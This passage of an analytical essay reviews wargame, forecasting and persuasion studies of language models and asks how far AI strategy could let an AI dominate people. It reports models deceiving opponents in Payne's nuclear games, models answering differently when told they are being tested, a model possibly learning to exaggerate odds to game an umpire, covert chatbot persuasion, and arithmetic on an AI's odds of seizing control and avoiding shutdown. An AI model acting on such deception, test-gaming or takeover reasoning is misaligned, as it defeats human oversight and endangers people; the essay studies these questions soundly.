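The models choose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Each action has a value that the models can't see. Artillery exchanges are worth 60, all-out conventional war 100, a nuclear strike on a military target 450, a threat to destroy cities 850, and all-out nuclear war 1,000. Nuclear-level actions also carry a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that pushes them one to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident knows the escalation was accidental.

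The side that takes the higher action gains territory. A lead of five points wins immediately, and otherwise the side ahead at the end wins. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a known deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

| Model | Won–lost, no deadline | Won–lost, deadline | Action matched announcement | Forecast within 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 72% | 66% |
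| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 75% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 50% | 51% |

The won–lost columns exclude games that models played against themselves. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back while its opponents took territory, even though it often described the danger accurately in its private notes. With a deadline, it reached 450 or higher in every game. If deadlines made no difference and its six wins fell at random among its 12 games, it would lose all four open-ended games only about 3% of the time. But the deadline games also had different stories, including an expected first strike and a plot to overthrow the government, so Payne can't be sure that the deadline itself caused the change.

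At least one side reached 450 in 20 of the 21 games, the exception being GPT-5.2 against itself. Payne describes this as nuclear use in 95% of games, but the actions worth 850 and 950 are threats, so a few of those games may not have included a strike. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. No model picked any of the eight actions that gave something up, however badly it was losing. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom deterred opponents, who backed down after only about a quarter of them.

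### Deception and prediction

Payne thinks Claude deceived its opponents skilfully. At lower levels of conflict, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but at the middle and higher levels it usually went further than it had announced. Payne interprets this as Claude building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later.

Some of this pattern comes from how he measured honesty. He counted an action as matching the announcement if the two were within 50 points of each other. A model that announced artillery exchanges (60) and then launched all-out conventional war (100) would therefore count as honest. But a model that announced a nuclear test (250) and then threatened the enemy's forces with nuclear weapons (350), the next step up, would count as exceeding its signal.

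The announcements also had little chance to mislead anyone. According to one part of Payne's appendix, a model sees its opponent's announcement only on the following turn, together with the action the opponent actually took. A false announcement could then damage a player's reputation, but couldn't disguise the move it described. Another part describes announcements as arriving before the opponent decides, so it isn't clear which version the models played.

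In one of Payne's main examples of deception, the model announced its move honestly. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as spending 18 turns building a reputation for restraint and then exploiting it with a devastating nuclear attack. But on that turn the model announced a campaign of several nuclear strikes and chose exactly that, and an accident turned it into all-out war. The private notes are better evidence of deception, because in them models reason about how to exploit an opponent's false beliefs. So the models did try to deceive, but it is uncertain how often they succeeded.

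The forecasts in the table are hard to judge because Payne doesn't compare them with a simple rule, such as always expecting the opponent to repeat its last action. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was easy to predict because its actions had an average value of 78. Claude played three of those games against it.

The models made some of their worst forecasts just before a deadline. In one game, Claude was close to complete victory on turn 11 of 12. It noted that GPT-5.2 had threatened nuclear action before without following through, and that desperation might change this, but it still forecast nothing worse than a nuclear test. GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy cities and won. Like the Israeli analysts of 1973, Claude had noticed the warning sign but relied on its existing view of the opponent.

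### Where the escalation came from

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models each run a simulated world of eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. All five models sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The researchers scored how dangerous the actions were, not whether they served the countries' interests, so the experiment is evidence about safety more than about strategic skill.

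In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) blame the training data, which contain much more writing about threats and deterrence than about how leaders calm a crisis. That is plausible, since Cold War strategists wrote at length about how to fight a nuclear war.

In Payne's games, though, the rules are explanation enough. If the two sides' actions have values *a* and *b*, the first side's gain in territory is roughly

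gain = k(a − b)

for some constant k. Raising *a* by 100 adds 100k to the gain, whatever the opponent does. There are a few complications. Threats to destroy cities count as only 350 until somebody has gone as far as a nuclear strike, for example, and heavy fighting wears down both armies. But in general the higher action gains ground, and the models could see this happen after every turn.

Payne sees GPT-5.2's defeats in games without a deadline as support for the theory that willingness to escalate brings leverage in a nuclear crisis. But under his scoring rule, a restrained player was very likely to lose whether or not the theory is true. The rule also explains why no model made a concession, since conceding loses territory and avoiding a war earns no credit. The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In the first-strike scenario, models were told that hesitation meant "total annihilation"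 and that success required decisive nuclear action.

It is hard to say whether GPT-5.2 played badly. It lost territory by holding back, but a government that cared more about its cities than about a disputed border might have preferred that policy to Claude's.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got very different results when they let models set their own goals and describe their moves freely. In their game, two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, had a bitter border dispute. At first both sides avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the countries again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

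The models had the same kind of training data throughout, so the data alone can't explain the change. The instruction made any compromise a failure for Red. More generally, Cohen thinks human players treat the survival of their society as the real goal, while a language model pursues whatever goal the game sets.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't claim to have found the cause. Unlike Payne's games, theirs had no menu of actions and, at first, no set goals. Either difference could matter. A researcher could separate the two by running all four combinations of goal or no goal and menu or no menu. If one change raised the share of games with nuclear use from 30% to 50%, the researcher would need about 90 games of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

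A model's choices can also depend on whether it is told that it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. The average answer was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when he added a sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average dropped from 26.8 to almost zero.

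The added sentence also changed which facts mattered most. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models, while with it, civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12. If one sentence can change a model's priorities this much, its behaviour in a wargame is weak evidence of what it would advise a real government. Many human players would presumably also behave differently in a real crisis.

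### Comparisons with experts and military staff

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with more than 100 national security experts who played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts responded in broadly similar ways overall but differed on many individual actions, and Payne summarises the models as significantly more aggressive. The results also depended on whether a model decided for the whole team directly or first wrote out a discussion among the team's members.

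In those imaginary discussions, the team members agreed with one another far too easily. The models' choices hardly changed even when the instructions described the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. A model that plays a pacifist and a sociopath almost alike would have trouble predicting a foreign leader. These models dated from 2023 and 2024, however, and the later ones in Payne's games described each other as distinct characters, often fairly accurately.

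The experts' choices are also an uncertain standard. They show what informed people would do in the crisis, but nobody knows whether they would have worked. If a model had found a better policy than the experts did, this comparison would have counted it as a deviation.

The same uncertainty affects attempts to use AI to play an enemy. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) evaluates an AI opponent in a wargame about a NATO crisis in the Arctic, where the aim is realistic and coherent behaviour. An AI could achieve this by reproducing a rival government's mistakes, so one that plays the role well may still be a mediocre strategist.

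*WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead used 1,208 questions with fixed answers, drawn from a Chinese wargaming platform with more than 400,000 recorded battles. There were 424 questions about reading the battlefield, 420 about an opponent's attitude to risk and reward, and 364 about choosing a course of action. About 150 people took part, ranging from beginners to military instructors.

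On the battlefield questions, people averaged 79.9 points and the best model, Doubao, scored 58.2. The gap was widest on questions about the overall situation, where people scored 85.9 and no model scored above 37.5. All four models' scores on that part are multiples of 1/24, so it probably had only about 24 questions, of which the best model would have answered nine correctly. The models were image-reading models from 2025 or earlier, and some of their mistakes may have come from misreading the map.

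An answer key, like an expert grader, can't reward an answer better than the one its author had in mind. Yin and colleagues also built an agent that plays whole wargames. This avoids the problem because a good plan can win even if nobody expected it to, but the plan only has to work under the platform's rules.

Military planners have begun to directly compare AI with human staff. The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints, known as DASH, test software that suggests how to respond to events in a battle. Small Wars Journal reports that AI cut the time to settle results in these exercises from hours to minutes. According to the Air Force's own account of one sprint, 97% of the best software's plans were viable and tactically sound, compared with 48% of the human teams' plans. The human teams also took much longer.

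That is an impressive result for the software, but a viable plan can still lose, and no enemy fought back against these plans. The study also compared the best software with human teams in general. The problems were mostly about choices such as which aircraft or weapons to send against a target. Officers can agree on what a sound answer to those looks like, but they would find it much harder to agree on whether to fight the war.

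Army researchers have been more cautious about AI's ability to command. In a US Army War College podcast, Metcalf, Wilcox and Spahr (2026) discuss wargames in which AI handled data and kept control of operations well but did not master the art of command. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) also warn that such systems appear intelligent while their effect on human decisions remains unexplained. A staff officer who receives a fluent plan from AI in ten seconds may check it less carefully than an officer who spent the morning writing it.

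### How much depends on the umpire

In a wargame, someone has to decide whether a plan works. In May 1942, Japanese naval officers rehearsed their attack on Midway in a tabletop game. Dice rolls gave American bombers nine hits, enough to sink two Japanese carriers. Admiral Matome Ugaki, who ran the game, reduced the hits to three, which sank only one carrier, and he later let that ship return to play. In the battle a few weeks later, Japan lost four carriers.

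Ugaki's ruling, a famous example of wishful thinking, was partly right. It concerned land-based bombers, which scored no hits on the Japanese carriers at Midway. Dive-bombers from American carriers did the damage. An umpire can therefore rule correctly on one attack in a game that fails to reveal the main danger.

Language models are starting to umpire wargames. The US Army War College's online journal, War Room (2026), describes seminars that used the models to speed up rulings, because games with strict rules had been slow and had become unrealistic. Loose rules let players try things the designer never thought of, but leave more to the umpire's judgment.

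In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how much this matters by taking 378 actions from nine games and changing who made the ruling while keeping every die roll the same. Under the fixed rules, a player states an action's chance of success, which sets the number that a 20-sided die must reach. A stated chance of 60% requires a 9, before adjustments for the arguments on each side. In other versions, an AI judge could adjust the number from the rules or set its own.

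When the same judge ruled on the same actions a second time, it changed 3% to 6% of the results if it had started from the rules, and 14% to 16% if it had set the numbers itself. These changes add up over a game, so a model could win one run and lose another with exactly the same moves. If a game depends on ten separate rulings and each has a 5% chance of changing on a second run, all ten stay the same about 60% of the time. If each has a 15% chance of changing, all ten stay the same only about 20% of the time.

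A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the 378 results produced by the fixed rules, but the total number of successes rose by only eight because most of the reversals cancelled each other out. Comparing only the success rates would therefore hide most of the disagreement between the panel and the rules.

Fixed rules give consistent answers, but not necessarily correct ones. In Epstein's version, a player who claims a 90% chance of success instead of 60% needs to roll only a 3, which raises the actual chance to 90% without any change in the plan. His players followed a script and couldn't take advantage of this, but a model trained by reinforcement learning on such a game might learn to exaggerate its chances instead of learning strategy.

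### Human players under the same standard

People also argue persuasively for plans that nobody can score. If a Soviet officer had fired a short-range nuclear weapon at an American ship in 1962, Kennedy's advisers might now sound foolish in the recordings of their discussions.

Payne's rules would have penalized the leaders of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev's withdrawal of missiles from Cuba and Kennedy's private promise to remove missiles from Turkey were both the kind of concession that no model ever chose. Khrushchev lost by the game's measure, although the Soviet Union survived.

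No people played Payne's game, so it doesn't show that people are naturally more restrained than models. People might have escalated too if they had seen territory go to whichever side escalated further. The results of human wargames have varied widely. The political scientist Reid Pauly examined Cold War games played by American officials and officers, and found that most were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But Proud Prophet, a large American wargame in 1983, ended in a nuclear exchange, and the overconfident volunteers in Johnson and colleagues' experiment were quick to attack.

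A fairer comparison would give people and models the same roles and information, without telling them who their opponents were. Meta did this when Cicero played Diplomacy, but Diplomacy has fixed rules and an undisputed winner. In a crisis game, researchers would also have to repeat each match under different umpires and definitions of victory. If a player kept winning whether the goal was to gain territory, preserve an alliance or avoid a war, its success probably wouldn't be due to a weakness in the scoring.

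## Whether weak human strategy makes AI dominance easier or harder

Governments lose many of the wars they start, and the officials in Friedman's survey were badly overconfident. Results like these may mean that people are poor strategists. If so, some writers infer that an AI could beat them easily. Others infer that strategy has very little effect on outcomes, since people have studied war and politics for thousands of years and still do badly, so an AI would gain little from being better at it. A third view is that an AI could dominate only through speed, numbers or technology, so the quality of anyone's strategy would make little difference.

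Much depends on headroom, which is how much better than the best humans any strategist could do, given the unpredictability of the world.

### The case that weak opponents lower the bar

An AI could outmanoeuvre governments with imperfect strategy, as long as it was better than theirs. People make many strategic mistakes that don't take genius to avoid, such as Argentina's badly timed invasion of the Falklands or the RAF's neglect of night bombing tests before the Second World War. An AI that merely avoided such mistakes might do well against opponents who kept making them.

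Sotala argues that even the best human forecasters leave room for improvement. One of his examples is Bill Flack, a superforecaster who had to estimate the chance that tests on the remains of Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader who died in 2004, would find the poison polonium. Flack began with the science, because polonium decays quickly and there might have been none left to find. Then he listed ways it could have got there. Israel might have poisoned Arafat, Palestinian rivals might have done it, or someone might have contaminated the remains later to incriminate Israel. Suppose these had independent chances of 10%, 10% and 5%. The chance of at least one is

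1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 23%

which is more than twice the estimate of a forecaster who thought only of Israel.

A person has to put one line of inquiry aside to follow another. Sotala expects that an AI could follow many at once while a supervising process combined the results. Human teams get some of this benefit, but each member has to read much of the same material and can share findings only as fast as the others can read them. Sotala also notes that superforecasters' estimates become less accurate when rounded to the nearest 5%, so even small refinements carry some information.

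### Hoel on contests that no intelligence can win

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, argues in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* that an AI could be 100 times smarter than people at everything they do and still have no way to conquer them. An ordinary player will beat it at chess if it has only its king and pawns. Hoel thinks great human StarCraft players would probably win consistently if the AI started 30 seconds late, because its workers and factories don't run any faster even if it thinks 100 times faster.

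Hoel then imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent must defeat every nation without dying. He compares it to a StarCraft match where the AI has one unit and human bases cover the rest of the map. He thinks no strategy would consistently win Conquer the World.

Hoel also thinks that intelligence matters less as a contest becomes more complex, because noise grows, useful data become scarcer, and numbers and position count for more. Barak and Edelman's argument about falling returns to skill supports this view. On this view, human failures in war reflect the nature of war more than the limits of human ability. Brilliant people have studied war since antiquity, and if people still lose half the wars they start, there may be little left to discover.

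Chess gives a rough idea of how large a disadvantage superhuman skill can overcome. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that when a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put humans back ahead. Engines can now give away about 2.4 pawns. By the usual count, each side's pieces are worth 39 pawns, so after almost 30 years of progress the engines' lead is worth about 6% of a side's starting pieces.

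But chess pieces never change sides, whereas Cortés won over the local allies who made up almost all of his army. One of Hoel's readers added that people can steer a chaotic system without predicting it, just as a general doesn't need next week's weather forecast if the plan works in any weather. The same reader thought that political systems respond to new threats far less flexibly than a single person does. Another expected people to hand over more and more decisions to AI until they depended on it and were themselves in the no-win position.

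Hoel's argument is strong when applied to a lone newcomer with no resources, but much weaker when applied to an AI that governments and companies already rely on. His StarCraft example is also a guess rather than the result of a match.

### Winning by speed, numbers or technology

At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and modern artillery killed about 10,000 of its opponents and lost about 50 men. Historians have criticised the decisions of its commander, Herbert Kitchener, but his army's advantage in weapons was so large that his mistakes hardly mattered.

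Barak and Edelman expect most of AI's power to come from the kind of work that produces such weapons, including engineering, research and hacking. They point out that the world economy has grown roughly 10,000-fold since the scientific revolution, while human brains have stayed the same. In their view, Newton differed from Archimedes mainly because he lived later and had more knowledge to build on. If AI speeds up research enough, whoever controls the results could win with mediocre strategy.

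Speed and numbers can also make up for ordinary judgment. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville writes that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. An AI at Preseen, a forecasting company he works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and Vatican newsletters for another. He thinks AI generally has worse judgment than people but needs it less often, because it has time to look up so much more.

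In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a site where people bet on future events. Such systems can bet on hundreds of questions a week. Alexander asked whether this one could repeat that return over the next seven months. The founder said no, because it had already taken the easy money and rivals with similar systems were arriving.

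The same limits could apply on a larger scale, since rivals would probably have AI tools too and new weapons would still take months to build. Strategy also still matters in this account, because someone has to decide which technologies to develop and when to use them.

### A simple model of skill and luck

Suppose the result of a contest is the gap in skill between the two sides, g, plus luck. Luck follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s, and the stronger side wins if the total is above zero. Its chance of winning is

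P = Φ(g / s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. With a gap of 1 and luck of 3, the stronger side wins 63% of the time. If headroom limits the gap to 0.3, it wins 54% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss.

Only the ratio of skill to luck affects these figures, so a record of wins and losses can't reveal either one separately. Imagine two worlds in which good human strategists beat average ones 54% of the time. In one, even the good strategists have learned little, so the gap between them and the average is small. In the other, good strategists are much better than average, but luck swamps the difference. Now add an AI that is 3 points better than the good strategists:

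| | Gap between good and average humans | Luck | Good human beats average human | AI beats good human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low skill | 0.3 | 3 | 54% | 84% |
| High luck | 1 | 10 | 54% | 62% |

The AI wins five contests out of six in the low-skill world but loses more than a third of them in the high-luck world. Human results are equally mediocre in both, so a historian might conclude in either case that humans are weak strategists. We therefore can't infer from human weakness alone how easily an AI would win. The table is also based on the assumption that an AI could be 3 points better than the best people, which depends on how much headroom there is above human skill.

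Hoel's argument adds a handicap to the model. If the AI is 1 point better but starts 6 points behind in resources, its chance of winning falls to Φ(−5/3), or about 5%. Better technology would raise that chance again by shrinking the handicap, even if the AI's strategy stayed the same.

### One contest or many

Over 25 contests, a gap of 1 adds up to an expected lead of 25 points. Luck partly cancels out, so its standard deviation grows only fivefold, from 3 to 15. The stronger side has a 95% chance of leading on total score. With a gap of 0.3, that chance is only 69%, and reaching 95% takes about 270 contests. An AI that bets on hundreds of questions a week can therefore make money with only a slight edge on each.

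The calculation assumes that luck is independent across contests. But an epidemic, a financial crash, or a false assumption that a planner relies on throughout can affect every contest at once. If half the variance in luck is common to all 25 contests, the stronger side's chance of leading falls from 95% to 68%.

Adding up scores also makes sense only if the loser can keep competing. An AI that tried to seize power and failed might not get another chance, because people could shut it down. With a gap of 1, an AI has a 77% chance of leading on total score after five contests, but only a 10% chance of winning all five. An AI that understood these odds would have good reason to avoid any contest if it couldn't recover from losing.

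The advantage reverses if the AI can survive its failures and people can't survive theirs. Suppose that each attempt to take control has only a 10% chance of success, but that different AIs or copies of the same one make 25 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93%

In practice the attempts would not be independent, because people would strengthen their defences after the early failures.

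### How much room is left in forecasting

Nobody can directly measure how much room there is to outperform humans in war, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related prediction that others can check. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that in many fields, including forecasting and persuasion, chance limits performance and people are already close to that limit. In a passage quoted in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, they predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

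One test of the forecasting prediction is ForecastBench, which asks people and AI systems about data series such as share prices and about events on prediction markets. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the scores on a scale where always answering 50% earns 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100:

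| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Typical superforecaster | 68.9 |
| Best specialised AI | 68.8 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 |
| Language models without special tuning | over 61 |

Harford concludes that people and AI are both much closer to guessing than to perfection, but that depends partly on the scale. As he explains, someone who gave a 68.9% chance to a series of events that all happened would score 68.9. The squared error of each forecast would be (1 − 0.689)², or about 0.097, which is 61% lower than the 0.25 for someone who always said 50%.

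Metaculus, a forecasting website, sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's score in each season, where zero would mean that the teams did equally well:

| Season | Bot team against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
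| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference is far too small to show that the professionals were really better, though four of the ten finished ahead of every bot. In another Metaculus competition, the summer Cup, bots held five of the top ten places in August, including first.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has held so far, since AI has caught up with the best human forecasters but has not clearly passed them. However, the latest scores would look the same if AI were on its way to a much higher level, because it would have to pass through the human level first. The bots gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, then one point by summer. One season is too short to show whether progress has stopped or only paused. Alexander expects the answer to become fairly clear by mid-2027 and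 decisive a year later.

Even the claim that AI has caught up on ForecastBench is disputed. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark compares today's AI with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment has a stake in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute that runs ForecastBench acknowledges the problem and planned a new round with people for autumn 2026. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters still led clearly on the prediction-market questions, by 80.3 to 75.8. By July, an AI system from the company Cassi ranked above them on those questions too.

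*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) has more relevant evidence on headroom. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price along with each market question. By August it had tested 527 forecasters, and none reliably beat that price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The market may already be near the limit of forecasting accuracy, or the test may have too few questions to reveal a small improvement.

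### Estimates of the ceiling

Daniel Reeves, who studied prediction markets, thinks the limit may be close. In a 2010 study he co-wrote, markets predicted sports results and film takings only 3% to 6% better than simple statistical models did. Alexander replies in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues deliberately make their contests hard to predict, for example by limiting what teams can spend on players. On Metaculus, where most questions concern world affairs, the best forecasters beat a constant guess of 50% by 0.13 on the Brier scale, while the markets in the sports study beat it by 0.04.

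Alexander estimates the ceiling on AI forecasting from the size of past advances. On his scale, an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters 35, the world's best team 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster about 100. If AI improves on people by as much as markets improved on simple models, it will stop at 56. If it improves by as much as the best team improved on ordinary superforecasters, it will reach 65, and a comparison with chess gives 85. He admits some of the arithmetic is very rough, but he sees about a 70% chance that AI will end up far beyond the best humans.

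He then considers events that markets give a 50% chance and that later happen. A forecaster at these three ceilings would on average have given them 54%, 56% or 62%. That looks like a tiny gain, but averages hide much of it. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster divides such questions into two equal groups and says 64% for one and 36% for the other. The average probability it gives to whatever happens is

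0.64² + 0.36² ≈ 54%

Even at the lowest ceiling, a government that bet on the likelier outcome could be right 64% of the time on questions where market odds were even. In the skill-and-luck model, that is about the same as a gap of 1 with luck of 3. At the highest ceiling, it would be right about 75% of the time. These would be large advantages over many decisions, but nobody would want to stake everything on a single decision.

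### Persuasion by debaters, canvassers and AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four persuasion experiments with 6,923 people. In three, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that tried to change their minds, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and could win £1,000.

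| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's side |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI at human speed and message length | about 9.7 points |
| AI without limits | about 12.9 points |

During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They narrowed the gap but did not close it. None of the 275 persuaders in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI.

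In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a chat with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage came mainly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and length. Under those limits, it only tied with the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

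Most of the effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the shift produced by the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by humans from 7.3 to 0.4.

Persuasion seems much weaker when people don't notice it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had a chatbot quietly argue against its users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject came up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that this moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, or 0.034 standard deviations, over the eight weeks. A shift that size would move a person from the middle of public opinion past about 1.4% of the population. A single open conversation moved people about ten times as far. The covert chatbot had about as much effect as campaign advertising.

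This is a disadvantage for a strategist that must hide its goals. A chatbot that reveals its purpose can present dozens of arguments in 15 minutes, but revealing it also gives people a chance to object or consult someone else.

The critical reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* lists Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that have failed or soon will. Hackenburg's results, in which AI clearly beat trained people, support the critics on persuasion in general, but the prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests. Nobody in these experiments gave up anything important, since agreeing with a policy requires no sacrifice and donors gave at most £1 to a cause they may have been glad to support.

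The results best support the view that AI would win through speed and numbers. AI could not clearly beat the best forecasters at judging events, and at human speed it argued no better than the debaters. But it can research hundreds of questions or argue with millions of people at once. This ability matters most in recurring contests, such as trading or election campaigns, and much less in a single confrontation that the AI must not lose.

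### How far forecasting and persuasion stand in for strategy

A strategist has to judge what would result from actions that nobody ends up taking. AI's forecasting scores don't measure this, and neither did people's scores in earlier tournaments. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026), researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute describe tests of conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, AI had done significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The researchers expect gradual improvement but think AI still trails the best superforecasters. So if AI matches people's scores on ordinary questions, those scores probably overstate its strategic skill.

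Forecasting scores may understate what a strategist could achieve, because an actor with enough power can remove some of the uncertainty that limits a forecaster. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who observes that the only way to be sure where someone will be tomorrow is to make them be there. Similarly, a government that isn't sure whether a neighbour will attack can fortify the border so that the answer matters less.

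Persuasion is closer to strategy because it changes what other people do, and coalitions depend on it. But Hackenburg's participants were strangers in paid online studies, with nobody arguing the other side during the conversation. A foreign minister has advisers, interests and many other people trying to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested. They add that if both sides in a contest have the same AI, power may go to the company that decides what the AI will argue for.

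The institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, to test whether an AI understands the effects of actions. They can load a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, then compare the result with the AI's forecast. Alexander accepts that the real world is harder to forecast than Freeciv, but hopes the gap between ordinary forecasts and forecasts about the effects of actions will be similar in both. Nobody has shown that it is, and the test relies on a simulator with fixed rules.
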